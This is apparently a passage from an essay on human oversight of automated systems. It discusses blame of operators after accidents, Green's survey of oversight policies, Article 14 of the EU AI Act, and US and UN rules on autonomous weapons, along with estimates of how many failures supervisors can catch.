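One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a filter that had caused trouble for weeks, and the filter clogged. Workers had also left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make things worse by shutting off pumps that would have cooled the core, but Elish objects to treating their actions in isolation from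 the decisions of the managers and designers.

Another example is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. At the most extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when a pilot did so, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

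The pilots had made a basic flying error with more than 30,000 feet in which to correct it, so they were not simply scapegoats. But Elish gives a reason why investigators and reporters would find fault with them whatever they did. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on flight 447 worked correctly, and the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

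Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her cases show that operators are sometimes wrongly blamed, but she chose them to illustrate this, so they can't show how common it is. She also writes more about public perceptions than legal liability, although the Tempe prosecution followed the same pattern.

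### What someone accepts with the job

An employer might reply that people who accept a supervisor's job accept its duties. Aviation law treats pilots this way. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this. Such a rule makes sense because passengers benefit if one person knows that the aircraft's safety is their job, and a pilot who expects to answer for an accident has more reason to prepare.

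The regulation gives the pilot authority as well as responsibility. A captain can refuse to take off with a faulty instrument. A remote supervisor who can't refuse a shift, see the machine's sensor data or stop the machine in time has accepted responsibility without the powers that would justify it. It also matters whether the supervisor knew about these limits when they took the job. Someone who has read the research and still promises to catch every failure is partly responsible for a false promise, but the employer who asked for that promise usually knows more about the machine and has more choice.

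Even a weak supervisor can perform some duties. The Uber operator could have put her phone away, so she was responsible for watching a television show even if no one could have monitored the car perfectly. Uber could also be responsible for leaving her alone in the car and rarely checking on her, since one party's blame does not reduce the other's.

Accepting the job does much less to justify other people's reliance on the supervisor. A signed job description can help decide whom to blame after an accident, but it isn't evidence that the supervisor will prevent one, just as promising to lift 300 kilograms doesn't make a person stronger.

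### Forty-one policies and what people can do

Many governments rely on human supervisors when they use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, welfare or a visit from child protection staff. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on such oversight. He sorted them by the main thing they require:

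| Requirement | Documents | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a computer | 20 | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR | A person who approves everything may be enough to avoid the limits |
| Human discretion | 14 | A Canadian rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often follow bad advice and override good advice |
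| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition | None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely |

The documents in the last group suggest that oversight is meaningful if people can overrule the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information themselves. Green argues that these conditions either do little good or are very hard to meet. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong.

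In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. It is also hard to tell whether a judge was wrong to detain someone, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. The racial disparity is stronger evidence of bad overrides, because it appears among defendants whom the algorithm rated equally.

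Most of this evidence comes from people in the loop, who had to decide a single case in front of them. Someone on the loop would usually have less time and no prompt to look. If people struggle with the easier arrangement, that is a reason to doubt they can manage the harder one, but the specific error rates don't apply to it.

Green also claims that oversight rules do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. In a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. But there is no reason to consult a score that must not affect any sentence, and if scores are allowed to affect sentences, the court's worries about their errors remain.

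Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A tool this inaccurate could still supply leads, but only if detectives were very good at checking them. If the system produced 100 matches, four of them right, and detectives rejected 90% of the wrong ones, they would still be left with nearly ten wrong matches and at most four right ones. The investigators may have been careless, but the department's leaders had chosen a system that needed exceptional care every time.

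In these cases, officials used human oversight to defend systems they had reason to distrust. The cases don't establish how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if the law had not offered oversight as a remedy. The Wisconsin court probably would have rejected one, since it made the judge's discretion a condition of using the algorithm. To answer the question more broadly, researchers would need to compare places with and without such rules.

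### Making institutions justify the system first

Green wants a government agency to justify an algorithm in a written public report before using it, rather than simply remove the human and let the algorithm decide. He would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most of the decisions that follow fixed rules. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases people should decide by default, and the agency would have to show that adding the algorithm improves their decisions.

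If the plan includes human oversight, the agency would also have to show that the oversight works. Developers would start with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, because these are quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who will use the system. The agency would keep measuring after the system goes live, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology.

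Green's proposal would reverse the usual burden of proof by treating oversight as ineffective until someone showed otherwise. It would also move responsibility toward the officials who choose the system. Operators could still be blamed, but less so if the agency had no evidence that they could do the job.

The proposal suits courts and welfare offices better than power stations. A court makes enough decisions for researchers to compare judges who use an algorithm with judges who don't, but the owner of a plant that fails once a year would have to stage failures. A short experiment would also miss the complacency that develops over months of reliable service, so monitoring after adoption is especially important. A city council can also approve a bad report, and Green accepts that public participation in such decisions is still an unsolved problem.

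### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted after that survey, has an article on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people remotely from their faces. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use.

The article then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, "duly monitor its operation", including by detecting anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

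The article covers all four steps of supervision: noticing, understanding, choosing and acting. It sets no standard for how often a supervisor must succeed at any of them, or how much time they need. A company could provide a clear manual, a monitoring screen and a stop button, and still have a supervisor who misses most failures. A regulator could object that such a system is not "effectively" overseen, but the article gives no test for effective oversight.

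Article 14 requires that supervisors be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a weak remedy. Green cites evidence that the bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine. More than a quarter of Volvo's test drivers hit the obstacle even though they knew their car's limits. Green also cites experiments in which people did better if they gave their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's output, but Article 14 does not require this.

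The rule for remote biometric identification is more specific and bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less if both people look at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate. A false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

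Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws. A system on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The people writing those standards could still ask for evidence that supervisors catch failures, which would make up for much of what the article leaves out.

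### Rules for autonomous weapons

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that replaced a 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when an autonomous weapon uses force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive kept this ambiguous phrase instead of clarifying it. Flexibility makes sense for weapons as different as a ship's gun and a small drone, but it also allows a commander who delegates nearly everything to the machine to argue that this was the appropriate level.

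The rest of the directive sets more concrete requirements. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must have clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, it must end the attack or prompt the operator for further input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

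Some weapons do not need this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's missile defense role seems to fit this description. These weapons protect people who could die while an operator hesitates, and they must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and controls. But the exemption relies on an operator when the operator has the least time to act, which for the C-RAM gun may be half a second. The weapons may select only "materiel" targets, meaning objects rather than people. That restriction can fail to protect people if the computer misclassifies a target, as it did when it classified the Tornado, an aircraft with two people in it, as a missile.

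Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a JURIST commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, quotes an April 2026 text from the chair of the expert talks, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the text, states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, ensure that people can anticipate and control their effects, and confine them to a defined area. The weapons should not be able to change their mission significantly, and people should be able to deactivate them in time.

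| Step | Article 14 | US directive | UN chair's text, as Winter sets it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | People can monitor the system and detect anomalies | Clear feedback on the system's status | No separate duty to monitor |
| Understand | People know its limits and can interpret its output | Controls that trained operators readily understand | People can anticipate the weapon's effects |
| Choose | People can disregard or override it | "Appropriate" human judgment | "Context-appropriate" judgment and control |
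| Act | Stop button or similar | Clear procedures for deactivation | Timely deactivation |

None of the three sets a minimum share of failures that supervisors must catch. The UN text relies least on their vigilance, because a fixed area and mission limit the damage even if nobody is watching. Winter thinks it says too little about intervention, such as cancelling or changing a single attack. He would require supervision throughout the operation, with the weapon always under an operator's direct control. His main reason is that AI systems can be biased, for example by treating all men of military age as fighters. This is a good reason to want a human check, but he doesn't show that an operator could carry it out at the speed of the weapon.

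This worry extends beyond lawyers. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised it at a hearing in Washington in September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is setting deadlines for the proposed command. The directive may therefore soon govern many more weapons.

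### How many failures would the supervisor catch?

Winter wants stricter human control, Heller would have people certify a weapon before its use, Green wants institutions to prove their case, and many campaigners want to ban weapons that nobody can properly control. They disagree partly over values and partly over the factual question of how many harmful failures a supervisor would catch in the conditions where people will use the system.

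Requiring more human control makes sense if supervisors catch most failures, or would with more time and information. A benefits officer who can phone an applicant before stopping a payment may be a good check on an algorithm. A person with real authority can also respond when conditions change in ways that no test covered. But a law can't give more time to a gun operator who has only half a second to act. Where supervisors can catch very few failures, stricter duties mainly give investigators more grounds for blaming them.

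Certification becomes more attractive as safety comes to depend more on the machine and less on the supervisor. Suppose a society will tolerate one harmful failure in a million tasks, and a machine is known to fail once in 100,000. Its supervisor then has to catch at least 90% of the failures. If the supervisor catches all of 29 realistic staged failures, the owner can be about 95% confident that the supervisor meets this standard. At one staged failure a fortnight, the test takes just over a year.

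If the supervisor catches only 14% of failures, the machine must fail no more than about once in 860,000 tasks. Showing this with the same confidence takes about 2.6 million tasks without a failure. A test that long is feasible for software that sorts parcels, but probably not for a weapon, because its makers can't reproduce a war to test it. Certifiers also need to test the machine together with the people who will use it, or they will repeat the omission that Elish found in the certification of autopilots, and to test again when the system or its surroundings change. The US directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

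Institutional oversight requires an organisation to test whether people can supervise a system effectively before using it, without presuming the answer. It also makes the organisation's leaders accountable for the result. Testing delays the system's use, which does harm if the system would have been better than the people it replaces. If the tests are too short or too easy, they may also produce a favourable report on a supervisor who will still miss most real failures.

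The case for prohibition is strongest where a single failure could kill many people and nobody can measure how often the machine or its supervisor fails. Those who want to use the system then have no evidence that it is safe. But a ban leaves the work to soldiers and police officers, who also make fatal mistakes. Some supporters of bans would still want them if failure rates were known to be low. Green opposes police facial recognition partly because a more accurate version would still expand surveillance, and many people think that no machine should choose whom to kill, however rarely it makes a mistake.
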